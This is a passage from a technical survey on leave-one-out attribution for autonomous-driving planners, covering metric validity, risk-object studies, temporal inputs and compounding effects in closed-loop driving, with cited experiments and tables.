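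They also found that the arm could succeed without returning to its original path. The evidence came from pairs of units in which a later input seemed able to make up for the loss of an earlier one. In 62.5% of these cases, on average across tasks, the later input helped the arm succeed but did not bring it back to the original path. A score based on distance from that path would count this as a lasting disturbance, even though the arm still completed its task.

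Comparisons of whole driving models provide related evidence. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the open-loop and closed-loop results of eight driving methods. The average displacement error and the error at the end point had a correlation of only −0.36 with closed-loop driving quality, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A score that accounts for safety and progress had a correlation of 0.90. Eight methods are too few to rule out a moderate relationship for displacement, but the results do not support treating distance between trajectories as a measure of driving quality.

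*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) found a larger discrepancy in a simple grid task, where a planner chose its moves using an imperfect model of the world. Two such models had total prediction errors within 1% of each other, but the planner's success rate differed by 60 percentage points between them. The difference depended on whether the errors affected the planner's decisions. This illustrates the same problem with judging an effect by its size, though it doesn't measure how often leave-one-out attribution misleads.

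### When influence is what people want to know

One reply is that people who ask why the car braked usually want to know what made it brake, not whether braking was a good idea. If the car brakes for a shadow, the shadow is the right answer, even though braking for it only wasted time. A list of the inputs that helped the car drive well would leave the shadow out.

This reply is correct, so outcome attribution can't replace leave-one-out attribution. Zablocki and colleagues adopt an account of explanation that includes whether changing a factor would have changed the decision, which is a question about influence. In the city example, the road sign is a good explanation of the left turn, but it is a mistake to conclude that the agent needed the sign.

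An engineer who wants to improve the model needs both kinds of score. The shadow and the road sign would both have a high influence. The shadow would also lower the return, which points to a reaction that training should remove. The road sign would not affect the return, so the model's reaction to it doesn't need fixing.

### Worse by what measure

Another objection is that a drive can only be worse according to some reward or driving score, and people can disagree about which one to use. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple checks to published driving rewards and found flaws in nearly all of them. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that researchers who set reward weights by hand have no intuitive guidelines for balancing the objectives of driving.

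In the lorry example, the choice of weights can reverse the result. Suppose overtaking earns 6 points for the time saved and loses 2 for the lane changes, which accounts for the rise from 90 to 94. If the engineer raises the lane-change penalty to 8 points, the return without the distant car becomes 88. The distant car now appears to have helped the model, although neither the model nor its driving has changed.

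An average reward can also hide rare disasters. If 98 of 100 rollouts earn 98 points each and the other two crash and score −100 each, the average is still about 94. That is higher than the average for 100 safe drives at 90 points each, though few passengers would prefer it.

A measure can sound reasonable and still give worse driving a higher score. Bench2Drive, a closed-loop driving benchmark, includes a comfort score that measures the share of moments in which the car's motion stays within fixed limits. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.73 between this score and the overall driving score across twenty published methods. The method with the highest comfort score had one of the lowest driving scores, 30.47.

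The paper gives several reasons. A car that barely moves is always within the limits. The limits come from ordinary human driving, but the benchmark consists of unusual situations that often require hard braking or a sharp swerve. The score also treats a slight excess over a limit the same as a large one. If an engineer used this score as the return, hiding a pedestrian from the model might appear to improve the drive because the car no longer brakes hard.

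Leave-one-out attribution also requires some choices of this kind. When the engineer compared speeds, the lorry ranked first, but comparing paths put the distant car first. Still, a reward is harder to settle on than a distance measure, because it requires judging which changes are good, not just which ones to count.

Researchers can check whether a driving score agrees with human judgement. *DriveCritic* (2025) argues that widely used rule-based scores apply fixed thresholds and so miss how experienced drivers balance safety, progress and social norms in complicated traffic. *DriveJudge* (2026) proposes a test, using 1,083 human-labelled samples, of whether a score can separate driving that people consider reasonable from driving they don't. A score that fails such a test is a poor basis for deciding which inputs the car needed.

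An engineer can also report collisions, travel time and comfort separately instead of adding them up. In the lorry example, this would show that hiding the lorry causes a crash, while hiding the distant car shortens the trip but adds lane changes. The crash would lower almost any sensible reward. Whether overtaking is an improvement depends on how much the passengers value a quicker trip.

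## Whether the inputs that change the plan are the ones that matter for safety

If the objects whose removal changes a plan the most were usually the ones the car might hit, an engineer could use leave-one-out scores to find the dangerous objects in a scene with a few forward passes and no rollouts. Researchers have tested this link since 2020, at first by comparing the scores with human judgements and more recently with planners' errors.

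### Risk defined as influence

*Who Make Drivers Stop?* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2020) defines a risky object as one that influences what the driver does. Earlier work mostly defined risk by predicting collisions. But drivers react to other road users far more often than they crash, so ordinary recordings contain many more examples of influence than of collisions.

Their method has two stages. First, a network learns from front-camera video to predict whether a human driver will go or stop, where "stop" also covers yielding and steering around something. Nobody tells the network which object the driver reacted to. Second, a program takes a clip in which the driver stopped, hides one tracked vehicle or pedestrian in every frame and runs the network again. It does this for each object in turn and selects

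$$i^* = \arg\max_i\ p_{\text{go}}(x_{-i})$$

where $p_{\text{go}}(x_{-i})$ is the network's confidence that the driver would go if object $i$ were missing. The confidence with everything visible is the same for all objects, so this is a leave-one-out ranking in which only a change towards "go" counts.

The network has to work with objects missing, so Li and colleagues also hid objects during training. They used partial convolutions, image filters that receive a mask along with the image and skip the masked pixels. In clips where the driver kept going, they hid a random object and kept the label "go", assuming that a driver who didn't stop for the object wouldn't stop without it. They could not do the same with the stopping clips. If a driver is waiting behind another car at a red light, the driver wouldn't necessarily go if that car were gone.

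They tested the method on 630 frames from a Honda dataset of human driving. In 2021 they extended it as *DROID*, which uses clips of almost seven seconds instead of one and also takes in lane markings, traffic lights and other parts of the road. The table shows how often each method selected the object that annotators had marked as the cause, averaged over ten standards for how closely the two boxes had to overlap:

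| Method | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random object | 15.1% | 7.1% | 6.4% | 5.5% |
| Most attention, 2020 | 36.5% | 21.2% | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Removal, 2020 | 43.0% | 27.0% | 39.8% | 81.0% |
| Most attention, 2021 | 25.0% | 9.6% | 18.7% | 57.4% |
| Removal, 2021 | 32.5% | 12.9% | 28.4% | 57.5% |

Removal scored lower in 2021 than in 2020, but the 2020 study trained a separate network for each of the four situations, while *DROID* used one network for all of them. Removal scored higher than attention in both years, though by only a tenth of a point for congestion in 2021. Pedestrians were the hardest case, perhaps because the software detected about 17 vehicles for every pedestrian.

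The labels make these results harder to interpret. Annotators knew the type of cause, such as a crossing vehicle, and marked the closest object of that type. A method can therefore score well by favouring nearby objects, and some of its apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. The test also left out stops for red lights and signs. The method always selects a vehicle or a pedestrian, so it would wrongly attribute those stops to one of them.

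In one clip, several pedestrians cross together and the 2020 method gives all of them high scores. Li and colleagues point out that this is wrong, because the driver would still have stopped if any one of them had been missing. They suspected that using partial convolutions to remove one pedestrian had also weakened the traces of those nearby. When they painted out each pedestrian instead, the scores fell. The training may also have contributed, because gaps appeared only in clips labelled "go", so the network could have learned to treat a gap as a sign that the driver would go. The network can't have relied on this entirely, since the same kind of training raised *DROID*'s accuracy on complete clips from 86.2% to 92.6%.

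These experiments test whether removal can find the object a driver reacted to, but not whether that object was dangerous, because the definition assumes it was. That assumption is reasonable for human drivers, who usually have a good reason to stop, but poor for a driving model that may brake for a shadow or fail to brake for a pedestrian.

### Cars that are harmless only if they keep their course

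A car in the next lane may be dangerous because it could change lanes into the ego vehicle, but if removing it doesn't change the current plan, its leave-one-out score is zero. *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving* (Gupta, Biswas and colleagues, 2023) adds a second score to identify such cars.

They first computed an ordinary removal score with LAV, a planner that uses lidar, by deleting the laser points inside a vehicle's box and measuring how far LAV's waypoints moved. Then they took each vehicle's likely path and altered it so that the vehicle braked hard, sped up or changed lanes. They altered the ego vehicle's path in the same ways, in case it had to make an emergency manoeuvre. If two paths came too close at the same moment, the vehicle got a collision score, which was higher the sooner this happened. Its final score was the larger of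 the two, after rescaling. For pedestrians, they used only distance.

To judge the scores, Gupta and colleagues hired 188 people with US driving licences. Each watched 15 short clips of CARLA traffic from above and marked the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they had to take over at the end of the clip. At least five people labelled each of the 409 clips, and an object counted as important if three or more had marked it. The measure was average precision, which is 1 when a ranking puts every important object ahead of every unimportant one:

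| Ranking | Average precision |
|---|---|
| All objects equal | 0.159 |
| Removal score | 0.466 |
| PlanT's attention | 0.572 |
| Collision score | 0.621 |
| Closest object first | 0.630 |
| Full method | 0.710 |

Removal did worse than ranking objects by distance, which is strong evidence against using a removal score as a list of what a driver should watch. The score may still describe LAV accurately, because the annotators were judging what might become dangerous rather than what affected LAV's plan. A car in the next lane can be a potential danger without affecting the plan. The lane change was the most useful of the three alterations. Without it, the full method's average precision fell to 0.565.

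Gupta and colleagues list one scene as a failure because removing a truck made LAV plan to slow down. The truck's high score is an error if the goal is to predict what the annotators would mark, but it is still useful for debugging LAV. Gupta and colleagues note that such cases can help find situations in which a planner goes wrong.

### A different path and a worse path

Another way to judge a road user's influence on the plan is to compare the model's path with the one a human driver took in the same situation. If removing that road user from the input makes the model's path less like the human's, the model was probably making good use of the information about them.

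Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues (2022), in *Importance is in your attention*, trained a trajectory predictor on nuPlan, a large set of driving recordings, and used its eight-second forecast of the ego vehicle's path as a stand-in for a plan. In 2,000 samples, they removed the road user that received the most attention from the model, then measured both how far the forecast moved and how much its error against the human driver's path changed.

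For the road user with the most attention, the attention weight had a correlation of 0.477 with the movement of the forecast and 0.228 with the change in its error. The figures were 0.341 and 0.116 for the road user with the second most attention, and 0.211 and 0.044 for the third. The tests on PlanT 2.0 showed that attention is an imperfect guide to influence, and here it was a much poorer guide to whether that influence made the forecast more accurate.

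Geometry explains part of the gap. Let $e(x)$ be the average distance between the model's path and the human's, and let $s_i$ be the leave-one-out score measured as an average displacement. By the triangle inequality,

$$\big|e(x_{-i}) - e(x)\big| \le s_i$$

If hiding a van moves the planned path by 0.2 metres, the error, measured as distance from the human driver's path, can't change by more than 0.2 metres. If hiding it moves the path by five metres, the error may change by anything from zero to five metres. A low score therefore rules out a large effect on this kind of error, but a high score doesn't establish one. The bound applies only to this error, and a shift of 0.2 metres could still determine whether the car hits a cyclist.

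The Waymo experiment by Roelofs and colleagues supports the same distinction. In one model, deleting the road users that annotators had marked as influencing the recorded car improved the forecast in 42.7% of examples, almost as often as deleting the unmarked ones did. It should have made the forecasts worse, since the car was responding to the marked road users. Most of the changes were small, but a few reached several metres.

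When Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers of road users that people had marked as relevant and road users they had not, deleting the marked ones changed the average error nearly three times as much. So road users with a large influence are more likely to be ones people consider relevant, but there are many exceptions. More training data reduced the exceptions in models of the same design, which suggests that they are partly due to faults in the models, not just in the labels.

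### Tests on planners in 2026

These early studies used models of driver behaviour, trajectory predictors and one older planner. In 2026 researchers turned to current planners and compared influence with unsafe plans rather than with human opinions.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExceptionDrive*, did the reverse of removing an object. They painted hazards into real street scenes from nuScenes, such as a pedestrian stepping out from a hidden spot or a collapsed road surface, and gave seven planners the images with and without the hazard. Over 3,181 pairs of scenes, they measured how far the hazard moved the plan and how often the new plan still ran into the hazard or another area the car should have kept out of:

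| Planner | Average shift of the plan | Unsafe plans |
|---|---|---|
| Impromptu VLA | 2.20 m | 78.9% |
| AutoVLA | 1.97 m | 81.9% |
| LightEMMA | 1.68 m | 79.5% |
| VAD | 1.68 m | 80.3% |
| ST-P3 | 1.57 m | 78.1% |
| OmniDrive | 1.40 m | 83.4% |
| DrivoR | 1.25 m | 92.1% |

The hazards clearly influenced the plans, but at least 78% of each planner's plans were still unsafe. The two planners that reacted least had the highest unsafe rates, while the other five showed no clear pattern. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the shift in the plans as a measure of sensitivity and judge safety separately. Some of the shift may be a reaction to the image editing rather than to the hazards. The test was open-loop, so the unsafe rates are not collision rates.

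The researchers could measure how much the reaction helped by checking the plans made without the hazard against the same forbidden area. If 95% of those plans entered it, for example, a rate of 80% with the hazard present would mean that the reaction prevented some collisions, even though it was usually inadequate.

*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* tested whether the overall pattern of influence can warn of a bad plan. It used three planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. The method hides sets of image regions, and it also measures how closely the planner keeps to its original trajectory when only those regions are visible. It combines the results of both tests into a map of influence across the six cameras.

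The study then reduces each map to three numbers: how concentrated the influence is overall, how tightly it clusters within each camera's image, and how unevenly it is divided among the cameras. The idea is that a planner relying on one small area is fragile. A simple statistical model combines the three numbers to predict how far the trajectory will be from the human driver's path and whether it will overlap another object.

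For scenes that had played no part in fitting that model, the results were:

| Planner | Correlation with trajectory error | Collision AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.298 | 0.763 |
| UniAD | 0.322 | 0.782 |
| GenAD | 0.343 | 0.779 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen plan with a collision gets a higher risk score than one without, so guessing would give 0.5. The number and arrangement of visible objects gave an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.61, so the maps were not just detecting crowded scenes. If an engineer had 1,000 plans and checked the 100 with the highest predicted error, about 40 of them would be among the 100 worst, compared with about 10 if the engineer checked 100 at random.

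This signal is useful, but it depends on the shape of the attribution map, not on which objects it highlights. A planner that relies on a pedestrian directly ahead and one that relies on a roadside advertisement can produce equally concentrated maps, though only the first relies on an input that matters for safety. The result therefore supports using attribution to flag plans for review, but not treating the highest-scoring region as the most dangerous one.

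The third test followed planners in closed loop. Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, attributed each plan to six driving rules, covering collisions, lane boundaries, the speed limit, the car's physical limits, comfort and progress. Each rule has a penalty $J_i$ that grows as a trajectory $X$ breaks it. The "pressure" from rule $i$ is the size of the penalty's gradient,

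$$g_i = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\,\big\lVert \nabla_X J_i(X) \big\rVert^2}$$

where $D$ is the number of values that make up the trajectory. High pressure means that a small change to the trajectory would change the penalty a lot. A small added network learned to estimate these pressures while the planner was running.

Ye and colleagues let the planner drive in the nuPlan simulator and compared each pressure estimate with how badly the car later broke the same rule. They looked two seconds ahead for collisions and eight seconds ahead for the other rules. On one set of scenarios, the average correlation within a drive was 0.160 for collisions, 0.234 for lane boundaries, 0.297 for speeding and 0.316 for lack of progress. When they shuffled the moments within each drive, the correlations fell to almost zero. The timing of the pressure therefore gave some information about later risk, though not much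 for collisions.

This result is weaker evidence of influence than it may appear. The test did not remove any of the input, and the pressure is calculated from the finished trajectory. If a plan passes too close to another car, the collision penalty is steep whether or not the planner took that car into account. The planner's own car then follows the first part of the plan, so some correlation between the pressure and later risk is to be expected. Ye and colleagues leave validation by intervention, including hiding inputs, to future work.

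### What human labels can settle

Human labels appear in several of these studies as the correct answer, but the annotators were answering different questions:

| Recordings | What people marked | Rule for counting an object |
|---|---|---|
| Honda | The closest object of the type that made the driver react | Two annotators, with a third checking that they agreed |
| CARLA | What they would watch out for if they took over | At least three people |
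| Waymo | Anything that might have influenced the car | At least one of five people |

The rule for combining annotators' marks can by itself reverse a label. In the Waymo data, 24% of the road users labelled as influences were marked by only one of the five annotators. Gupta and colleagues' rule would have labelled all of these unimportant. Roelofs and colleagues deliberately let one mark be enough because they wanted to be sure that the road users they deleted were irrelevant. That suits their purpose, but it makes the labels a poor standard for measuring precision.

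None of the three questions was about the model under test. People can judge what a careful driver should watch and guess well why a human driver stopped, but they can't tell from a recording which objects affected a neural network's output. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez make this objection to earlier tests of attention and define relevance as an object's effect on the vehicle's driving. Roelofs and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They consider relevance scores from algorithms unreliable, partly because removal misses redundant objects, and suggest using human labels to check the scores.

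Both positions are defensible because labels can show that the model responds to the wrong things on the road, but not that a leave-one-out score describes the model incorrectly. If people agree that a pedestrian matters but the pedestrian's score is zero, either another input is enough to produce the same plan or the model fails to respond to someone it should.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that their broad definition can be narrowed to safety when an application requires it. This works for objects that already affect the plan. But an object the model wrongly ignores has no effect on its driving, so even the broad definition would leave it out. To find such objects, an engineer needs a standard from outside the model, such as human labels, traffic rules or a check for collisions.

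The car that stops to give way at the T-junction shows how easily whether an input changes the plan gets confused with whether it matters for safety. Removing the car left Autoware's plan unchanged, but the annotators in the CARLA study had marked such a car as important. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* takes this disagreement as a sign that its measure is more accurate than human labels.

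The leave-one-out score reflects Autoware's plan more accurately than the annotators' choices do. However, Autoware planned with the car's true future path, on which the car stopped. The annotators had to decide what to watch without knowing what would happen next, and drivers sometimes fail to give way. A fairer comparison would also give Autoware a path on which the car doesn't stop, as Gupta and colleagues did when they altered the paths of other vehicles. If Autoware then planned to brake, the car would be irrelevant to the original plan but still worth watching. If it planned to drive on into the car's path, the annotators would have identified a danger that the leave-one-out score didn't reflect.

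## Inputs that carry the past

The input that a driving model receives at one moment usually describes earlier moments too. A single camera image doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a reason to include past images. An engineer who wants to hide a pedestrian from the model therefore has to decide at which moments to hide them.

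Driving models keep the past in several forms, and many combine them:

- stacked frames, where the model receives the last few images together. Alpamayo 2 Super receives four from each camera;
- object tracks, where other software follows each object and passes on its velocity or past positions;
- recurrent memory, where the network carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next. It no longer has the old images, but they still affect the hidden state;
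- the ego vehicle's own speed, acceleration or recent path, which researchers call ego status or ego history.

### One frame or all of them

Suppose a model plans from four camera frames taken half a second apart, and a pedestrian is crossing the road in all of them. The model plans a speed of 2 m/s. Painting the pedestrian out of only the latest frame raises the planned speed to 2.2 m/s, which gives the pedestrian a score of 0.2 m/s. Painting the pedestrian out of all four frames raises it to 6 m/s, which gives a score of 4 m/s.

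The frames are redundant, like the two cars at the T-junction. The low score correctly shows that the car would still have slowed down if it had just lost sight of the pedestrian. This isn't a fault in the model, because a pedestrian who disappears for half a second has probably just passed behind something. To find out whether the car slowed down for the pedestrian at all, the engineer has to edit the pedestrian out of every frame, as Manalu and colleagues did. With a recurrent network, the engineer has to rerun the model without the pedestrian, starting from before the pedestrian first appeared.

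*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning in driving VLAs, includes a time window in its definition of a cause. An object is "active" if its absence throughout the last two seconds would have changed the ego vehicle's present speed, acceleration or change of heading. An active cause is "sustaining" if it still constrains the car and "triggering" if it did so only earlier in the window. A pedestrian who has just reached the pavement could be a triggering cause of the car's low speed. A language model proposed these labels and people corrected them, so they describe the scene rather than what any particular driving model responds to.

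Even editing the pedestrian out of all four frames may not be enough. If the car has already slowed from 8 to 4 m/s for the pedestrian, its speed history still shows the braking. A model that tends to continue the car's current motion may keep braking with no pedestrian in any image, and the pedestrian's score will then be too low.

### Repeating the last motion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera also films the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model trained on these recordings can learn to brake only when the light is on. It will match the recordings well but drive badly, because the light comes on only after the driver brakes. A model trained with the dashboard covered drives better, even though it has less information.

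The car's own past path can mislead a model in the same way. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V, which compared two models that differed only in whether they received this path. The model with the path better predicted the expert's actions in recordings it hadn't trained on. When the models drove, however, it covered 54% of the distance the other model did and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38, though the collision counts varied widely.

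Wen and colleagues use a car waiting at a red light to explain why this shortcut is attractive. The expert brakes at every step until the light changes, then accelerates. A model that repeats the expert's last action is right at every step but one, yet on the road it would never set off. They call this the copycat problem, and *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) notes that it is also known as the inertia problem. It can arise even when the last action isn't an input, because that action can often be inferred from two successive images.

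To look for copying, Wen and colleagues trained models on pairs of successive observations in six simulated robot-control tasks. They measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the models' actions were easier to predict than the expert's, and in one the prediction error was one-eighth as large. The more predictable a model was compared with its expert, the worse it tended to perform.

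These were simulated robots, but current driving models can fail in a similar way at green lights. *DriveMA* (2026) shows three scenes in which the car has been standing still and the light is now green, but a planner called RAP tends to stay where it is. DriveMA first chooses a general action, here "accelerate", and then plans to move off. The scenes were selected, so they don't show how often RAP makes this mistake.

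### Hiding the car's own motion

Leave-one-out attribution can test for this shortcut by comparing the effect of hiding the ego history with the effect of hiding the images. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind on nuScenes, where 73.9% of the data is straight driving. They first trained a small network on the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and route command, without images. Its average error over three seconds was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a planner that also uses cameras.

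That result alone doesn't show that VAD ignores the road. Li and colleagues therefore altered VAD's inputs one at a time:

| Change to the input | Average error against the human driver's path |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 m |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m |

These figures are errors, but the triangle inequality uses them to give bounds on the leave-one-out scores. Blanking the images moved the plan by at most 0.37 + 0.46 = 0.83 metres on average, while setting the speed to zero moved it by at least 6.16 − 0.37 = 5.79 metres. The speed input had a much larger effect. The images still helped a little, since blanking them raised the share of plans that crossed a road boundary from 2.47% to 3.71%.

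However, a large effect from the speed input doesn't prove copying. A speed of zero means the car is stationary, so VAD sensibly planned to stay almost still. The 6.16 metres therefore reflect false information, not missing information. Any other fixed speed would cause the same problem. The engineer could instead average the plans over a range of speeds plausible for the scene, as Covert and colleagues recommend for hidden inputs in general.

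A good driver's next position also depends heavily on current speed. A car travelling at 15 m/s can't be only one metre further on a second later, whatever is in front of it, so even a perfect planner would have a high attribution score for ego history.

The score for the images can also understate their importance. In a recording, the ego history comes from a human driver who was watching the road. If that driver was already braking for a van, the falling speed is a sign that something is ahead. A model with blank images can then continue braking, so blanking them changes little. Li and colleagues left the past path out of their small network because using it risked leaking the answer.

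In closed loop, the history comes from the model's own driving. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Impromptu VLA given one front image and a text description of the car's last three seconds. Removing the image raised its open-loop error by only 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres, but lowered its closed-loop safety score by 14.6%. This fits the idea that recorded history makes up for missing images, but the evidence is modest because the model collided in 76.6% of the closed-loop scenarios even with the image, and shuffling the image in large blocks raised its safety score by 8%.

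Cercola and colleagues hid the inputs of Alpamayo 1.5 one at a time in 120 recorded clips and measured how far the model's plan shifted along the road and sideways. Removing the ego history shifted the plan along the road roughly ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. The difference was much smaller for sideways shifts. In 273 other recorded moments with a stationary object ahead, the planned travel distance had a correlation of 0.645 with the car's speed and 0.009 with the distance to the object. Most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb and none required braking, so a good driver's plan would also have followed the speed.

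A better test keeps the ego history fixed and changes the scene so that the car has to respond. Cercola and colleagues did this with their paired CARLA scenes. When an obstacle blocked the lane, 58.1% of the planned trajectories ran into it. They then looked for the reason in two further experiments:

- They trained a simple classifier to detect the obstacle from the model's internal representation of the images. It did so almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998.
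- They steered the trajectory generator away from the obstacle, using its exact position and leaving the network's parameters unchanged. The share of trajectories that ran into it fell to 14.5%.

The model therefore had the information and could produce a braking plan, but the obstacle had too little effect on the planned speed. This is much better evidence of a fault than a high score for ego history, because here the car clearly needed to brake.

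### Every combination of images, history and reasoning

Hiding inputs one at a time may miss an influence, because another input can make up for the hidden one. Chembu and colleagues tested two driving VLAs, Alpamayo 1.5 and OpenREAD, with every combination of images, ego history and the model's written reasoning as inputs. They used a single scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light.

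When they kept the reasoning, they replaced it with five texts that called for different behaviour: caution because of a pedestrian, an emergency stop for a red light, fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If the text influenced the trajectory, the five plans should have spread apart. When they hid the reasoning, they compared the plan with the car's recorded path. They judged both results qualitatively:

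| Images | Ego history | Effect of swapping the text, OpenREAD | Effect of swapping the text, Alpamayo 1.5 | Deviation with no text, OpenREAD | Deviation with no text, Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | Shown | None | None | Some | None |
| Shown | Hidden | None | None | Some | Some |
| Hidden | Shown | Some | None | Large | Large |
| Hidden | Hidden | Clear | None | Large, unusable plan | Large, unusable plan |

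Swapping the text made no difference to Alpamayo 1.5 in any combination. It affected OpenREAD's trajectory only when the images were hidden. An engineer who swapped only the text would wrongly conclude that OpenREAD's trajectory can't respond to the text.

Hiding the images disturbed both models more than hiding the ego history did, whereas Cercola and colleagues found the opposite for Alpamayo 1.5's movement along the road. The two results are hard to compare because the first comes from a visual judgement of a single scene, including sideways errors, and the second from measurements averaged over 120 clips. "None" may also cover small effects, such as the shift that Manalu and colleagues measured when they changed Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision. Chembu and colleagues call their probe an existence proof, which is about as much as one scene can support.

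### Scoring moments in a sequence

Two methods from outside driving divide the credit among moments as well as inputs. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) calculate Shapley values for recurrent networks in *TimeSHAP*. They point out that if an engineer freezes the hidden state and changes only the current input, the current input gets all the credit. TimeSHAP instead replaces parts of the sequence, including past inputs, with average values from the training data and runs the network on the edited sequence. It can score one moment with all its inputs (such as a frame, for a driving model), one input over all moments (such as a pedestrian in every frame), or one input at one moment (such as a pedestrian in a single frame).

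Bento and colleagues measured how much each event in a sequence contributed to the score of a model that detects bank fraud. On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score. In one sequence of 286 events, the transaction under review contributed almost nothing, while a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48 to a total score of 0.84.

WinIT, which Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, looks for the moment at which important information arrived. Write $i_{a:b}$ for the change in the prediction at time $b$ when one input is hidden from time $a$ up to time $b$. The score of that input at an earlier time $a$ is

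$$I_a = i_{a:b} - i_{a+1:b}$$

For the latest moment, the score is $i_{b:b}$. WinIT replaces the removed inputs with values that a second model generates from the earlier part of the sequence. It then averages each moment's scores over several later predictions, so it can detect delayed effects.

In the four-frame example, suppose hiding the pedestrian in any two frames changes the planned speed by 0.5 m/s and hiding them in any three changes it by 1 m/s. Applied to this one plan, with the pedestrian simply painted out, the methods give these scores in m/s:

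| Frame | Hide this frame only | WinIT's subtraction | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Latest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

WinIT's subtraction assigns most of the credit to the oldest frame because the pedestrian was already visible there. Hiding that frame alone changes the plan by only 0.2 m/s, so it isn't indispensable. The frames have equal Shapley values because each contains the same information.

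Leung and colleagues tested WinIT on artificial data in which a spike in one series changed the correct label two steps later. WinIT scored 0.996 at finding the spike, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, while hiding single observations scored 0.005. On a harder artificial dataset, Dynamask, a competing method, scored slightly higher than WinIT (0.278 against 0.26). Neither WinIT's paper nor TimeSHAP's includes a test on a driving model.

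Both methods keep the rest of the recorded sequence fixed. Suppose the car slowed steadily from 8 to 4 m/s over the four frames. Hiding the pedestrian in all of them doesn't change the speeds in the ego history or the camera's position for each image. If the pedestrian had never been there, the car might have continued at 8 m/s. It would then be three metres further along the road, and the latest frame would show a different view.

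## Effects that build up as the car drives on

A leave-one-out score compares two plans made from the same position. If an engineer keeps an input hidden and lets the model drive, each later plan starts from a different position than it otherwise would have. These small shifts can add up, or later plans can cancel them. An effect can also appear after the plan has ended, or depend on how other road users react. An input can therefore have a low score but a large effect on the drive, or the reverse.

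### Small shifts that grow or fade

Suppose hiding an object raises the planned speed by 0.5 m/s. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez count a change in PlanT 2.0's speed only if it exceeds 2.0 m/s, so on their scale this object has a relevance of 0.25 and is irrelevant. But if the model replans ten times a second, the extra speed carries the car another 0.05 metres in each step. Write $d_t$ for how far the car is ahead of where it would have been with the object in its input. Then

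$$d_{t+1} = (1-k)\,d_t + 0.05\ \text{m}$$

where $k$ is the share of the existing offset that the model corrects in each step. On an empty road the model has no reason to give back the extra distance, so $k$ is 0. If it is following another car, it may slow down as the gap closes, so $k$ might be 0.2.

| Correction per step | Offset after 1 second | Offset after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None ($k = 0$) | 0.50 m | 1.5 m |
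| A fifth of the offset ($k = 0.2$) | 0.22 m | 0.25 m |
| The offset grows by a tenth ($k = -0.1$) | 0.80 m | 8.2 m |

The change in a single step is the same in every row, so leave-one-out attribution cannot distinguish the rows. With $k = 0.2$, the offset stops growing at 0.25 metres, because the model then corrects 0.05 metres in each step, as much as removing the object adds.

A negative $k$ means each new plan increases the offset. This can happen when the car gets into positions that are rare in the training data and the model drives badly there. The figure of 8.2 metres is only an illustration, since no real offset keeps growing at a fixed rate for long.

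An engineer can roughly estimate $k$ without a full rollout by moving the ego vehicle half a metre forward in the input and measuring how much of that shift the new plan corrects. But $k$ changes with the situation, so one such test isn't enough to predict a whole drive.

### The same change in one plan and over a drive

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of effect in the same models. They replaced the reasoning that a VLA writes before it plans, rather than hiding an input, and kept everything else the same. In the open-loop test, the car followed its original plans while the researchers recorded how far each altered plan reached. In the closed-loop test, the car followed the altered plans.

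They drove Alpamayo 1.5 along an empty city street in CARLA with a green traffic light. The table shows how much farther the car planned to drive, or did drive, with each text than with the model's own reasoning:

| Inserted text | Planned distance over 2 s, open loop | Distance driven after 2 s | After 4 s | After 5.9 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own text, put back in | 0 m | 0.0 m | −0.2 m | −0.6 m |
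| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.083 m | 0.0 m | 0.0 m | +0.2 m |
| Stop for a pedestrian | −0.346 m | −1.6 m | −7.7 m | −14.9 m |
| Stop for a stationary car | −0.391 m | −2.1 m | −10.2 m | −20.1 m |

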